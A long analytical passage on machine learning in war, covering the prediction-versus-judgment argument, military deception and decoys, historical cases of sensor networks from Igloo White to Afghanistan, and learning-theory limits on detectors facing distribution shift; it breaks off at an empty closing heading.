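Watts and McMaster wrote about networks, and Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, extended the doubtful view to machine learning with an argument from economics. They define prediction as filling in missing information, which includes labelling a picture as well as forecasting an event. Machine learning makes prediction much cheaper. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever is used with it, as cheaper bread sells more butter. Prediction is used with data, its raw material, and with judgment, which they define as deciding what the possible results are worth.

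The difference between prediction and judgment is easy to see in a decision to fire. Suppose a model gives a probability p that a truck carries a rocket launcher. If destroying a launcher is worth G, and destroying a truck full of flour does harm H, then the commander should fire only when

p > H / (G + H)

At p = 80%, a commander who thinks the harm equals the gain has a threshold of 50% and fires. A commander who thinks the harm is nine times the gain has a threshold of 90% and holds back. Both have the same prediction from the model, and training the model better would not determine how much value they should place on a civilian's life.

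If a commander can settle such values in advance, one judgment can govern thousands of automated decisions. If the right answer depends on local details, somebody has to judge each case, and cheaper predictions mean more cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by this test and by the supply of data:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
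| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

War tends to move tasks down and to the right in this table. Data become scarce and unreliable, and judgments become matters of life and death on which allies, politicians and soldiers disagree.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an able adversary facing a good model to "change the problem" the model has learned to solve. The familiar ways to do this are new tactics and poisoned data, both forms of adversarial shift. But they also expect adversaries to present targets that raise harder moral questions and to attack the legal and political support for using force. If the enemy parks a launcher beside a hospital, the detector can identify it correctly and the commander still faces a harder decision. Retraining the model doesn't help, because the detection was already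 correct. For this reason, Goldfarb and Lindsay think wars with AI may become longer and less decisive, while most commentators expect them to become faster.

They reason mainly from how earlier technologies changed work. The analogy is plausible, but we can't infer from it how much human work will remain. AI systems now do a good deal of planning and analysis that in 2020 looked like a human job. The definition of judgment still holds, since somebody has to choose the goals, but it doesn't determine how many people an army needs to do that.

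### Stable tasks, and who controls the data

One objection is that much military work is stable and bounded. Armies order spare parts, schedule repairs, pay soldiers and plan deliveries, and past data should be a good guide to all of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay agree, and they expect many such tasks to be fully automated. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short version of their argument published in The National Interest early in the Ukraine war, lists administration, personnel and logistics as the most promising uses, because civilian firms do the same things. But it adds that "even these activities are full of friction". An efficient resupply system could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined resistance.

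The distinction between office work and combat is only a rough guide. Demand for engine parts is predictable while trucks wear out at the usual rate, but much less so after the enemy starts bombing depots. Who controls the data seems a better guide. A task is safe for a learning system when the enemy can't change the inputs, or would gain too little by changing them to bother.

Physical limits on the enemy can make a combat task look more bounded than it is. A ballistic missile has to follow a predictable arc, but the computer scientist David Parnas doubted that missile defence could be automated reliably, as *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) recounts. In the 1980s Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's project to shoot down Soviet missiles. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys though nobody would know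 beforehand what either looked like, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Parnas noted that military software usually becomes reliable because people fix it in the field. Programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships, and soldiers in Vietnam had left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

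Lindsay accepts that modern machine learning is less brittle than the rule-based AI that Parnas knew. He thinks the deeper obstacle is that commercial AI depends on institutions. A ride-sharing company can automate routing and billing because it has standard maps, enforceable contracts and records of earlier trips. War disrupts all of these, and major wars are so rare that there are few past examples to learn from. He therefore expects armies to use AI mostly where they can create orderly conditions for it, and to add a great deal of administration as they try to create them.

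Rarity is the weakest part of this argument. It applies fully to nuclear war, which nobody has practised, but a war that lasts for years and produces archives of drone footage gives engineers far more examples. Lindsay also joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away. The pace of the American campaign against Iran has made that look dated, at least on speed.

The difficulty also depends on what the system is supposed to tell a commander. In *Fighting with Data*, an Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) points out that operators can, at least in principle, check a classifier's report of a tank against the sensor data, so its past performance gives them some reason to trust it. But when a system predicts what the enemy intends or recommends a plan, they may have nothing to check its output against. Even afterwards, people may disagree about whether a plan was good, because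 the best available plan can fail and one based on a meaningless correlation can succeed.

Pfaff proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, data and software by how well it fits its surroundings, meaning whether it makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations, and improves with feedback. In his opening example, a model flags armoured vehicles parked in an odd pattern. The staff suspect a feint or a guard around something valuable, so they search for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit one explanation or the other. This is sensible, but a clever enemy staging a feint would also provide the radio signals and the trucks.

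Pfaff holds, much as Clark and colleagues do, that the advantage goes to whoever adapts faster, but he does not base his case on friction. He also cites evidence that complicates Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast. According to a Georgetown University report, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to run a fire-support operation with 20 people, significantly fewer than it had needed in the Iraq War. This does not refute the forecast, because the count leaves out people elsewhere who maintain the cell's data and software. But it does suggest that human judgment can become more important while fewer people at headquarters exercise it.

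### Fog-of-war machines

Friction hampers every side in a war, but researchers who study deception think AI will help the side that is hiding. In *Military Deception* (2019), the RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal called deception a possible "killer app" for AI. They described a contest between "finders" and "hiders" and argued that most strategists had wrongly assumed new technology would favour the finders.

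Geist and Blumenthal's technical example is the generative adversarial network, which trains two models against each other. A generator makes fakes, a discriminator tries to spot them, and each improves from the other's results. The best-known products are photographs of people who do not exist, but Geist and Blumenthal expected the method to produce fake sensor signatures of military targets too. It can also produce images that look like an ordinary room at first glance but contain no recognisable object. A hider might arrange decoys, radio traffic and real equipment to similar effect on a battlefield, leaving analysts with plenty of data that makes no sense.

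They called automated planners that would design such schemes "fog of war machines". A hider has complete data on its own forces and can model them in detail, while the finder has to learn about them from partial and possibly false observations. The hider can also add telltale signs of fakery to its genuine radio traffic, so that a detector of fakes has no clean examples of genuine traffic to learn from.

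This asymmetry is real but incomplete, because the hider knows its own tanks very well but knows little about the enemy's classifier. A generator trained to fool one discriminator may not fool a different one, so the hider has to guess what software the enemy is using or learn from which vehicles the enemy attacks. Building a plywood object that looks right on camera and radar from every direction is also much harder than faking an image file.

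### When another sensor helps

A finder's first answer to a good decoy is usually another sensor. Whether this helps depends on how differently the real thing and the fake affect it. In the standard rule for updating on evidence:

odds after the reading = odds before × P(reading | real) / P(reading | decoy)

If a decoy produces a given reading exactly as often as a tank does, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a hundred more such readings don't change the odds that the target is a tank. Several sensors are therefore harder to fool than one only if each detects something the decoy maker failed to copy, so one sensor the maker didn't expect can be more useful than ten the maker planned for.

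The rule compares only the explanations someone thought to include. If these are "tank" and "decoy", it can't identify a wrecked tank with a heater inside. Geist and Blumenthal made a similar point about software that combines reports from many sensors to track many targets. Every such program depends on assumptions, and wrong assumptions lead to wrong conclusions however good the data are. The full calculation is also too large to do exactly, so engineers use approximations that sometimes give wrong answers. A deceiver who understood these approximations could design deceptions to exploit them.

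### The price of faking and the price of checking

Deception may also be cheaper than detection. A hider pays for each fake, but a finder has to check both the fakes and the real targets, and every check takes up a sensor, an analyst or a missile. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives the example of Russia's decoy drones, which are made of foam or wood and carry a lens that imitates the radar signature of an armed drone. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more.

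The same example shows that faking's cost advantage over checking can shrink when someone invents a cheaper check. Ukraine answered with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500. If a decoy costs, say, $8,000 and one interceptor usually brings it down, the side sending decoys now spends more on each one than the defender spends to stop it.

Maurin worked in a command post during the fighting at Pokrovsk in Ukraine. In January 2025 his unit did not know whether Ukrainian troops still held a trench, so he made a radio call pretending to be inside it and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker there with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner. A single false radio call had led the Russians to reveal that they were in the trench.

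From this he argues that armies should practise deception at every level from the section to the corps, and aim it at both the enemy commander and the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides. A decoy that fools nobody might still slow this chain by using up analysts' time or computing capacity. Maurin says the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result", and the trench story concerns people reacting to a voice on the radio. He has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. He nevertheless concedes that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label a known fake, which would limit many decoys to a short period of surprise.

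Deception also takes effort to maintain. A fake tank battalion has to move now and then, leave tracks, give off heat and receive supplies, or somebody will notice that it never does anything. Geist and Blumenthal admit that commanders have often been reluctant to use men and equipment for deception instead of fighting, and that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than none. They blame part of the poor record on amateurish planning. Software could improve the planning, but troops and vehicles would still have to carry it out.

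### Nuclear weapons and unseen forces

The stakes are highest where one side's survival depends on hiding. A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back, so some of its missiles must survive a first strike. Suppose it keeps 50 launchers moving on roads, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker finds all 50 only about 8% of the time. Suppose the country then adds 450 decoys that the attacker can't tell from the launchers. If the attacker can destroy 200 of the 500 objects, it would on average hit 20 launchers and leave 30. In this calculation, deception makes a first strike less tempting, which should make everyone safer.

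Geist and Blumenthal emphasise the drawback. Anyone who cannot tell launchers from decoys cannot be sure that there are only 50 launchers. Inspections and gestures of openness lose much of their value when each side suspects an elaborate show, and governments that know their information is incomplete may stay on alert for longer and buy more weapons. They predicted a "more jittery world" in which countries can no longer tell whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Geist returned to the subject in a 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. The two effects can exist together, so that both sides are unwilling to strike first but still unable to relax. Which effect dominates probably depends on whether the deception hides weapons from attack or interferes with the systems that warn of one, because a false warning could start a war.

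### Where the two views part

Both views imply that an enemy will undermine what a model has learned, but they differ about who suffers most. Watts holds that friction affects deceivers too. A truck towing a decoy can break down, or a friendly unit that wasn't told about the plan can report the fake battalion as real. Geist and Blumenthal think that the hider starts with an advantage and that automated planning will add to it. The disagreement is old, since Sun Tzu held that all warfare is based on deception, while Clausewitz considered deception a last resort.

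Whether friction or deception is the main problem also affects what an army should buy. If it is friction, the army should spend on reserves, training and people who can carry on when the software fails, and it can have some confidence that the enemy's software is failing too. If it is deception, the army might do better to buy decoys than a more accurate detector.

An audit of mistakes could help decide between the two views. After a battle, investigators would need to check whether the enemy had disguised or faked each object that either army's detectors got wrong, or whether the cause was rain, a damaged sensor or an old map. If friction matters most, ordinary causes should account for most errors on both sides. If deception is as cheap as its advocates think, most errors should involve disguised or faked objects, and the army doing more of the searching should fare worse.

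## Why did information dominance fall short?

By 2009 the Pentagon had given up some of its most ambitious plans for information dominance. One explanation is that the technology was immature: sensors were scarce, radios were slow, and analysts couldn't look at everything that came in. If so, better AI may make information dominance achievable. Another explanation is that the technology worked well enough until the enemy reacted to it, in which case the enemy may react to better AI too. Organisation makes it harder to choose between these explanations, because an army can collect the right information and still fail to deliver it to the people who need it.

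### Fighters with a shared picture

The best evidence for networking comes from American fighter pilots. In the mid-1990s, at Congress's request, the Air Force compared F-15s that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that others have detected. The comparison used more than 12,000 regular training sorties, flown by day and by night, in fights ranging from two against two to eight against sixteen. An AWACS radar aircraft directed the Blue side. The opposing Red side had only voice radio, and its capability stayed the same throughout.

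| Red aircraft "destroyed" per Blue aircraft lost | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

At the daytime rates, destroying 100 Red aircraft would have cost Blue about 32 aircraft without the link and about 12 with it.

In 2005 RAND published a study of why this happened, *Air-to-Air Combat With and Without Link 16*. The AWACS antenna turns once every ten seconds, and in that time a controller can read out the positions of about three aircraft. In a four-against-four fight, that leaves five fighters without an update. Ten seconds later the old positions are nearly useless, because the aircraft have moved too far. Link 16 has 128 time slots per second, and each can carry the position of one aircraft.

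Pilots said the link spared them from building a map in their heads from spoken numbers. Wingmen, who before had mostly guarded their leaders, now had time to attack. One Blue fighter could also chase a Red aircraft towards other Blue fighters waiting with their radars off, because every Blue pilot could see where those fighters were.

The kill ratios are convincing, since the sample was large and the improvement was almost the same by day and by night. There is much less evidence for the explanation, because RAND had no records of what the pilots knew or decided in those fights. Its researchers formally interviewed two pilots, talked to four more, and modelled the opening of a single four-against-four fight. They scored the quality of decisions at 0.2 with voice alone and 1.0 with Link 16, but based those scores on pilots' opinions about which tactics each system allowed. John Garstka, who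 had helped write the theory of network-centric warfare, monitored the project for the Pentagon.

Red pilots were presumably trying to win, but they could not acquire their own data link or new equipment to counter Blue's. The experiment therefore measured the value of a network before the enemy has adapted to it. The sky also has fewer hiding places than the ground. Some of the benefit came from Blue pilots knowing where other Blue pilots were, the kind of knowledge McMaster thought networks provided best.

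### From a training ground to Mosul

RAND looked for a similar effect on the ground by studying the Stryker brigade, an Army unit with wheeled armoured vehicles and a digital network. One comparison used exercises at an Army training centre in Louisiana, where a resident force of American soldiers plays the enemy and tries hard to win. This opponent had more freedom than Red did in the air. When attacking a mock town, an ordinary light infantry brigade suffered about ten casualties for each one it inflicted, while the Stryker brigade suffered about one. But the Stryker brigade also had armoured vehicles and more scouts, so we can't credit the network with all of the improvement.

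*Networked forces in stability operations* (2007) extended the comparison to a real war, covering three units that served in Iraq's northern provinces, around Mosul, between 2003 and 2005. The 101st Airborne Division, which had only limited digital communications, served first, followed by two Stryker brigades with the full network.

Here the enemy was free to act as it liked, which makes the setting more realistic but weakens the comparison. The units served one after another while the insurgency was changing, and a division has several times as many soldiers as a brigade, so a count of attacks or casualties cannot separate the network's effect from other causes. If attacks rose after the 101st left, the cause could have been the insurgents' growing strength or the smaller American force, regardless of what the network contributed. If a Stryker brigade did well with fewer soldiers, its vehicles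 might be part of the reason.

### Counting trucks in the dark

The first big attempt to see a hidden enemy with sensors and computers came much earlier, during the Vietnam War. North Vietnam sent supplies south by truck along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads through the jungle of Laos. The trucks moved under cover of darkness, trees and bad weather. Since Laos was officially neutral, the United States could not send large ground forces to stop them.

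Defense Secretary Robert McNamara first wanted a manned barrier along the zone between the two Vietnams, with electronic sensors to detect movement, according to *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history of the campaign. The part that grew in Laos was called Igloo White. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, it had three elements, which began working together in late 1967: sensors dropped by aircraft along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, other aircraft that circled overhead to relay the signals, and an Infiltration Surveillance Center that received them. Some sensors picked up engine noise and others detected vibrations in the ground. The Air Force dropped 20,000 of them along the trail, according to Correll's *Igloo White*.

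This was Owens's system of systems in outline, almost thirty years earlier. The earlier system detected a great many trucks, and aircrews reported destroying a great many. But a sensor that picks up the sound of a passing truck can't show whether a bomb later destroys it, and a pilot at night can easily mistake a damaged truck for a wreck or count one that somebody else has already counted.

In 1971, staff of a US Senate subcommittee visited Laos and reported that most American officials did not take the Air Force's counts of destroyed trucks seriously. Even Air Force officers generally discounted them by about 30%. The total claimed for the previous year was far higher than the number of trucks the American embassy believed North Vietnam had. This was barely possible, because the Soviet Union and China kept sending more trucks, but it casts doubt on the claims. Nobody could go and count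 the wrecks, so the Air Force had no ground truth to check its claims against.

North Vietnam also reacted. Its engineers cut bypasses and repaired roads, its drivers used camouflage and parked under trees by day, and its gunners made the sky over the trail more dangerous for slow aircraft. The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a website about the campaign, includes claims it calls unverified that soldiers moved the sensors or drove trucks in circles around them to imitate a large convoy. The known failures can be explained without these claims. In 1972 North Vietnam attacked the South with tanks, some of which had come down the trail.

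Equipment and organisation seem to explain most of the gap between trucks claimed and trucks destroyed. The sensors couldn't confirm a kill, and commanders who measured progress by trucks destroyed had little reason to count strictly. Enemy action explains more of the gap between destroying trucks and stopping supplies, because an enemy that can replace its trucks and build new roads can keep supplies moving without fooling the sensors.

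*The War against Trucks* allows for both explanations. According to its foreword, a method that succeeded in tests may fail in combat against a capable foe, but "what fails on one battlefield may succeed years later on another".

### Afghanistan, where the enemy learned in weeks

The American campaign in Afghanistan in 2001 was a much better test of the idea. Small special forces teams worked with local militias to find targets and guide aircraft to them. In *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, Biddle (2002), then at the US Army War College, reconstructed the fighting from documents, 46 interviews with participants and visits to the battlefields.

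At first the Americans saw nearly everything they needed to. Taliban soldiers stood on ridges against the sky and came out to inspect bomb craters while observers were still watching. At Bishqab on October 21, American teams picked out targets 8 to 10 km away. By the next day, teams were reporting that Taliban crews had smeared their vehicles with mud.

At Bai Beche on November 5, the defenders had trenches with overhead cover. The Americans knew where the trench system was but could not locate all the fighting positions inside it, so they bombed the whole area for more than two days. Enough defenders survived to stop the first attack. In December, al Qaeda fighters south of Kandahar crept along dry stream beds to within 100 or 200 metres of American and allied positions before anyone noticed them.

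In March 2002, American troops attacked al Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in Operation Anaconda. Beforehand, the Americans used every available surveillance system to search an area of ten by ten kilometres. Biddle found that they discovered fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions before soldiers made contact on the ground. Most of the fire that American troops received came from positions they had not seen. The count includes only positions that somebody eventually identified, so if any were never found, the share discovered before contact was even lower.

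One of these positions lay under a rock overhang that blocked the view from above. In Biddle's photograph, taken from close by, it looks like a shadow. Its occupants could stay off the radio and send messages by runner, and in robes they looked like local herdsmen when they moved around. A better detector might have picked up a path or a resupply trip, but it could not have identified a gun that appeared in none of its images.

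Because the Taliban communicated poorly, comparing their forces in different places helps show how much of this was a reaction to American sensors. By the battle at Bai Beche, defenders in the north who had already seen the bombing were hiding carefully. Around Ac'capruk, which had escaped heavy bombing until then, other Taliban still had vehicles and heavy weapons exposed on the hillsides, where American observers could identify them from 4 or 5 km away. The Americans had much the same equipment in both places in the same week, but got very different results.

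This is good evidence of learning, but some of the change came from meeting a different enemy. Al Qaeda's foreign fighters, who were better trained than most Afghan Taliban, did more of the fighting as the campaign went on. A detector trained on the Taliban in October would have had much the same problem in either case, because it would have learned mainly from people who stood on ridges.

Poor organisation added to the problems in Operation Anaconda. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Central Command, the headquarters for the region, estimated that there were several hundred to 1,000 enemy fighters around Khowst and Gardez. The order for the operation gave a figure of 125 to 200 for the valley itself. The operation's commander, General Hagenbeck, admitted a year later that the Americans probably had only "about 50 percent of the intelligence right". They expected to outnumber the enemy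 seven to one but found the two sides about equal. The mistake was partly in choosing which estimate to believe, so a sharper camera would not necessarily have prevented it.

The positions were missed mainly because of what the enemy did, though the terrain helped. Biddle points out that useful cover is also common outside the mountains. On one Normandy battlefield of 1944, woods and buildings now occupy only 26% of the land, but more than 80% of the one-kilometre squares contain some, so a soldier there is rarely far from a place to hide.

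### What front-line units knew in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders could watch their own forces move on a screen. Garstka told AFCEA that nobody had ever had such a picture on so large a scale. The commanders' picture of the enemy was much less clear. Garstka said this was partly because friendly and enemy positions were on different networks, which caused some of the main problems commanders faced.

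Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's armoured battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates on April 2. He later recalled a warning that a single Iraqi brigade was on its way. In his account, three brigades attacked that night, with tanks and from several directions. His battalion beat them, but the network had not given him an accurate warning of the attack.

Equipment and organisation were probably more to blame for this than enemy cunning. Columns of tanks are among the easiest things to find on a battlefield, and using darkness is an old trick. It seems likelier that the Americans failed to look in the right place, or that somebody higher up knew and could not get the message to a fast-moving unit in time. Both problems can be fixed, so Iraq is the strongest case here for the view that the technology was simply immature.

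It also shows why Watts's doubts survived a successful invasion. Marcone's battalion could afford a bad surprise because it had heavy tanks.

### Knowledge in place of armour

The Army was then planning vehicles that would be far more vulnerable if the enemy surprised them. Future Combat Systems, which entered development in 2003, was to be a family of armoured vehicles, drones, robots and sensors joined by one network. The first plans called for vehicles of about 20 tons, light enough to fly in a medium transport aircraft, while an Abrams tank weighs around 70. The Army reasoned that crews who saw the enemy first could avoid him or destroy him from a distance, and would therefore need less armour. The designers also planned devices to shoot down incoming rockets, but they expected much of the protection to come from knowing where the enemy was.

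This requires a much higher standard of knowledge than finding targets does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vehicle drives past ten ambushes, and that the network has the same independent chance of finding each one beforehand:

| Chance of finding each ambush | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A system that found 90% of the enemy would serve bombers very well. But over ten ambushes, a lightly armoured crew relying on it would still drive into at least one unexpectedly about two times in three. That estimate assumes that each miss is independent of the others, which is unrealistic because an enemy who discovers a type of ambush that the sensors miss can use it ten times.

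The program never reached a battlefield. The estimated size of its software almost tripled, to about 95 million lines of code, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that only a few of its 44 critical technologies were fully mature. By then the Army had spent about $18 billion and expected the program to cost roughly $160 billion in total. Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April that he would cancel the vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the program in June.

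The delays and the cost came mainly from immature equipment and the decision to develop everything at once, but Gates objected to the vehicles for a different reason. He said that a design that relied on greater awareness to make up for less armour did not adequately reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. The insurgents' most effective weapon there was the roadside bomb, which someone could bury at night and leave with nothing moving or transmitting nearby. A network helped only if it found the bomb before it exploded, while heavier vehicles could withstand some of the explosions.

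The two explanations apply to different parts of the failure. Better engineering might have delivered the vehicles on time, but it would not have stopped an enemy from choosing the weapon the sensors were worst at finding. That last point is an inference, since insurgents never attacked one of these vehicles.

### Mattis and the limits of prediction

Planners had meanwhile tried to extend information dominance from finding the enemy to predicting what he would do. In "effects-based operations", they started with the result a commander wanted, such as a government giving in, and worked back to the actions that should produce it. US Joint Forces Command promoted a version that treated the opponent as a system of linked parts, much like the nodes and links McMaster had criticised. In the 2002 war game Millennium Challenge, a retired Marine general had embarrassed a force using an early form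 of the method.

In August 2008 General James Mattis, the command's new head, told his staff to stop using the method and teaching it to others. His guidance argued that it depended on a level of predictability and a knowledge of the enemy that nobody could attain. People and governments adapt to what an attacker does, so a plan that treats them as a machine will go wrong. Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon influenced Mattis, because he thought similar ideas had confused Israeli commanders there.

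Mattis made an exception for what he called closed systems. If an air force wants to shut down a power grid, engineers can work out which parts matter and then check whether the lights go off. This exception fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's later distinction between tasks with clear goals and plentiful data and tasks without them. Mattis also did not reject sensors, networks or precise weapons.

His guidance records an experienced commander's conclusions but did not test them, and several Air Force officers replied that he had attacked a bad version of a sound idea. He described a shortfall that arose because staffs had built procedures that needed information they could not get, and because opponents did not behave as the diagrams showed. Faster computers would have filled in the diagrams sooner without solving either problem.

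### The defenders' reply

Defenders of networking can fairly say that critics have judged it against a promise of perfect sight, which Owens never made. Garstka claimed that the ability to share information in Iraq improved by a factor of 10 to 100, and that "it didn't need to be a perfect network". Afghanistan also supports his case. Most of the aircraft there were old designs, but AFCEA reported that special forces on the ground could share information with them more precisely than before.

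Biddle is a critic, but his account gives this reply some support. At Tarin Kowt on November 18, a Taliban column drove up an exposed road towards a village whose defenders were ready to flee. The defenders would probably have lost, but a few American commandos radioed for air strikes, and the survivors of the column ran. Biddle argues that precise firepower was crucial to the whole campaign, but that capable ground troops had to find and overcome the enemies who survived it.

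Still, improving information sharing by a factor of 10 or 100 does not improve combat results by the same factor. In air combat, Link 16 multiplied the kill ratio by about 2.6, under nearly ideal conditions and against an opponent who had no way to respond. That is an enormous gain for a radio, but it falls far short of removing uncertainty from battle.

The reply best supports the modest claim that a networked force usually fights better than the same force without a network. The record supports that claim too, which is enough to justify buying data links. The record gives much less support to the bolder claim that a commander can rely on knowing where the enemy is and so do without reserves, armour or infantry. Link 16 and Tarin Kowt are not evidence for the bolder claim, because in both cases the enemy was in the open.

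### What better software could have changed

Machine learning would have helped with some of these failures. Igloo White's operators had to interpret crude signals from thousands of sensors, and a modern model could probably have distinguished trucks from thunder and aircraft much better. In Iraq, software could have combined the pictures of friendly and enemy forces and sent Marcone's battalion only the reports that concerned it, if secrecy rules had allowed the two networks to connect.

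Machine learning might also have made the exaggeration of truck losses worse. If the Air Force had trained a model to estimate those losses, using aircrews' claims as the right answers, the model would have reproduced their exaggeration. It would still have scored well in testing, because the test answers would have come from the same aircrews.

Better software could have found the hidden positions in the Shah-i-Kot valley only if the sensors had recorded some trace of them. It could have detected faint traces across thousands of images that tired analysts missed. Nobody knows how many of the missed positions left such traces. Running a current model on the original imagery and comparing its results with the positions soldiers later found would answer much of this question.

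So far, the history supports a prediction about types of target more than about machine learning as a whole. Sensors did well against forces that moved in the open, massed or behaved as they had before the first attack, but badly against small groups that stayed still, kept off the radio and had time to prepare. A detector trained on the first kind of target will probably find fewer of the second. In Afghanistan, the shift from the first kind to the second took about two weeks to become serious.

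We cannot tell from this history how large the difference will be now. In 2002 the Americans had a few drones and aircraft to watch a valley, whereas an army with thousands of cheap drones can look under an overhang from the side and come back an hour later. All of these cases also involve the United States against opponents with far fewer sensors, so we can learn little from them about a war in which both sides have such drones and have to hide.

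Hiding also limits what a force can do. The fighters under the rocks could stay hidden because they were defending ground they already held. The column at Tarin Kowt had to take a village, which it could not do while hidden. An army that forces its enemy to choose between moving and staying hidden gains some advantage, even if its detector never finds the fighters who stay put.

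## Can a model be guaranteed against data the enemy chooses?

Some results in learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from examples, apply to every possible detector, including those nobody has built yet. They help assess the claim that the next detector will be better, which can't be settled from history because the record covers only particular sensors used against particular enemies. Learning theory also offers guarantees that hold against a hostile opponent, but each depends on conditions that are hard to meet in war.

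### Three sources of error on a new front

Suppose an army trains its tank detector on pictures from one front and uses it on another. The standard limit on how badly it can do there comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*:

E_use(h) ≤ E_train(h) + ½D + λ

Here h is the detector, which engineers choose from a family of possible detectors, such as all the settings of one neural network. E_train(h) is the share of vehicles it gets wrong on the old front, and E_use(h) is the share it gets wrong on the new one. The divergence, D, measures how different the pictures from the two fronts are, as far as this family of detectors can distinguish them. The shared error, λ, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single detector in the family can achieve.

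To calculate the divergence, take any two detectors in the family, h and h′, and count how often they disagree about a picture. If they disagree on 2% of the old pictures and 30% of the new ones, the gap is 28 points. D is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

D = 2 × max |P_train(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_use(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|

The proof compares h with the best shared detector, h*. On the new front, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. On the old front, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most E_train(h) + E_train(h*). Moving to the new front can raise that rate by at most ½D. The error rates of h* on the two fronts sum to λ, so adding these terms gives the formula. If the detector errs on 5% of vehicles on the old front, the largest gap is 28 points and λ is 4%, then it errs on at most 37% on the new front.

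The army measures the training error before fielding the detector, so an opponent has little influence over it unless they can poison the training data. The opponent can easily raise the divergence with nets, paint and new vehicles, but engineers can detect the increase because they can estimate the divergence without any labels. Roughly speaking, they train a second program to tell old pictures from new ones, and the better it does, the larger the divergence.

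Concept shift raises the shared error without leaving such a trace. Suppose covered trucks make up 20% of the vehicles on both fronts, but carry flour on the old front and rockets on the new one. D is zero because the pictures are the same. But a detector gives the same picture the same label on both fronts, so its label for any covered truck is wrong on one of them, and λ is at least 20%.

Engineers sometimes try to reduce the divergence by training a network so that its internal features can't be used to tell which front a picture came from. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, warns that this can reduce the divergence while increasing the shared error. For instance, removing the difference between bare and covered vehicles from the features may also remove whatever distinguishes a covered tank from a covered truck.

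The formula is better for sorting out causes of failure than for predicting a number. A modern neural network is so flexible that some pair of its settings will probably disagree far more on one front than on the other, which pushes ½D towards 100% and makes the limit useless. The limit holds for any data the enemy chooses, but the army needs pictures of those data to estimate D. If the enemy repaints its vehicles tonight, an estimate made last month won't cover the repainted vehicles.

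### Vehicles unlike any in training

A high upper limit doesn't prove that a detector will do badly, so a better method might still work. But for some kinds of change, no method can be guaranteed to work.

Suppose a detector errs on 5% of vehicles that look familiar. The enemy then gives 40% of its vehicles an appearance that never occurred in training. Imagine two possible worlds that match in every familiar case but assign opposite labels to the unfamiliar vehicles, so that whatever is a tank in one world is a truck in the other. The training data are identical in both worlds, and so are the new pictures, so the detector gives the same answers in both. If it is wrong about a share e of the unfamiliar vehicles in one world, it is wrong about 1 − e of them in the other. In at least one world, then, it gets at least half of them wrong, and its total error there is at least

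0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 3% + 20% = 23%

A detector that tosses a coin for each unfamiliar vehicle has this error rate in both worlds. One that calls every unfamiliar vehicle a truck errs on 3% of vehicles in one world and 43% in the other. More training data of the old kind hardly helps, because even a detector that never errs on familiar vehicles can't be guaranteed an error rate below 20%.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). Even if a learner has as many unlabelled pictures from the new front as it can use, and any given picture has the same label on both fronts (pure covariate shift), it still needs both a small divergence and a small shared error. If only one of these is small, there are cases in which any learner has at least a 50% chance of an error of 50% or more.

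One of their examples uses points on a line. The training points are the odd-numbered ones, all labelled 0, and the points in use are the even-numbered ones, all labelled 1. Simple rules that cut the line in two can hardly separate the two sets, so the divergence is almost zero. Covariate shift holds too, but only because no point appears in both sets. A learner that trains on the odd points gets nearly all the even ones wrong.

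The same paper shows that the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training pictures that resemble the new ones, can make a model worse. It describes two tasks that look identical to the learner. Reweighting reduces the error from 100% to almost zero in one and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. An engineer without labels from the new front can't know whether reweighting will help or hurt.

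The objection that these worlds are contrived is a good one for natural changes such as snow, but weaker for changes an enemy makes. Nature doesn't choose labels to defeat a model, and a tank under an unfamiliar net still has tracks, a gun and a hot engine that a detector could recognise. An enemy, however, decides what goes under the net, and can put tanks there this month and trucks next month.

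Training a model on more varied data leaves fewer vehicles unfamiliar to it, and the enormous image collections used to train large models probably include something like most disguises. Zhao accepts that this breadth helps but points out that the training mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to say exactly which new conditions it covers. An army might get much better results from such a model and still be unable to predict when they will stop.

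### Declining to answer

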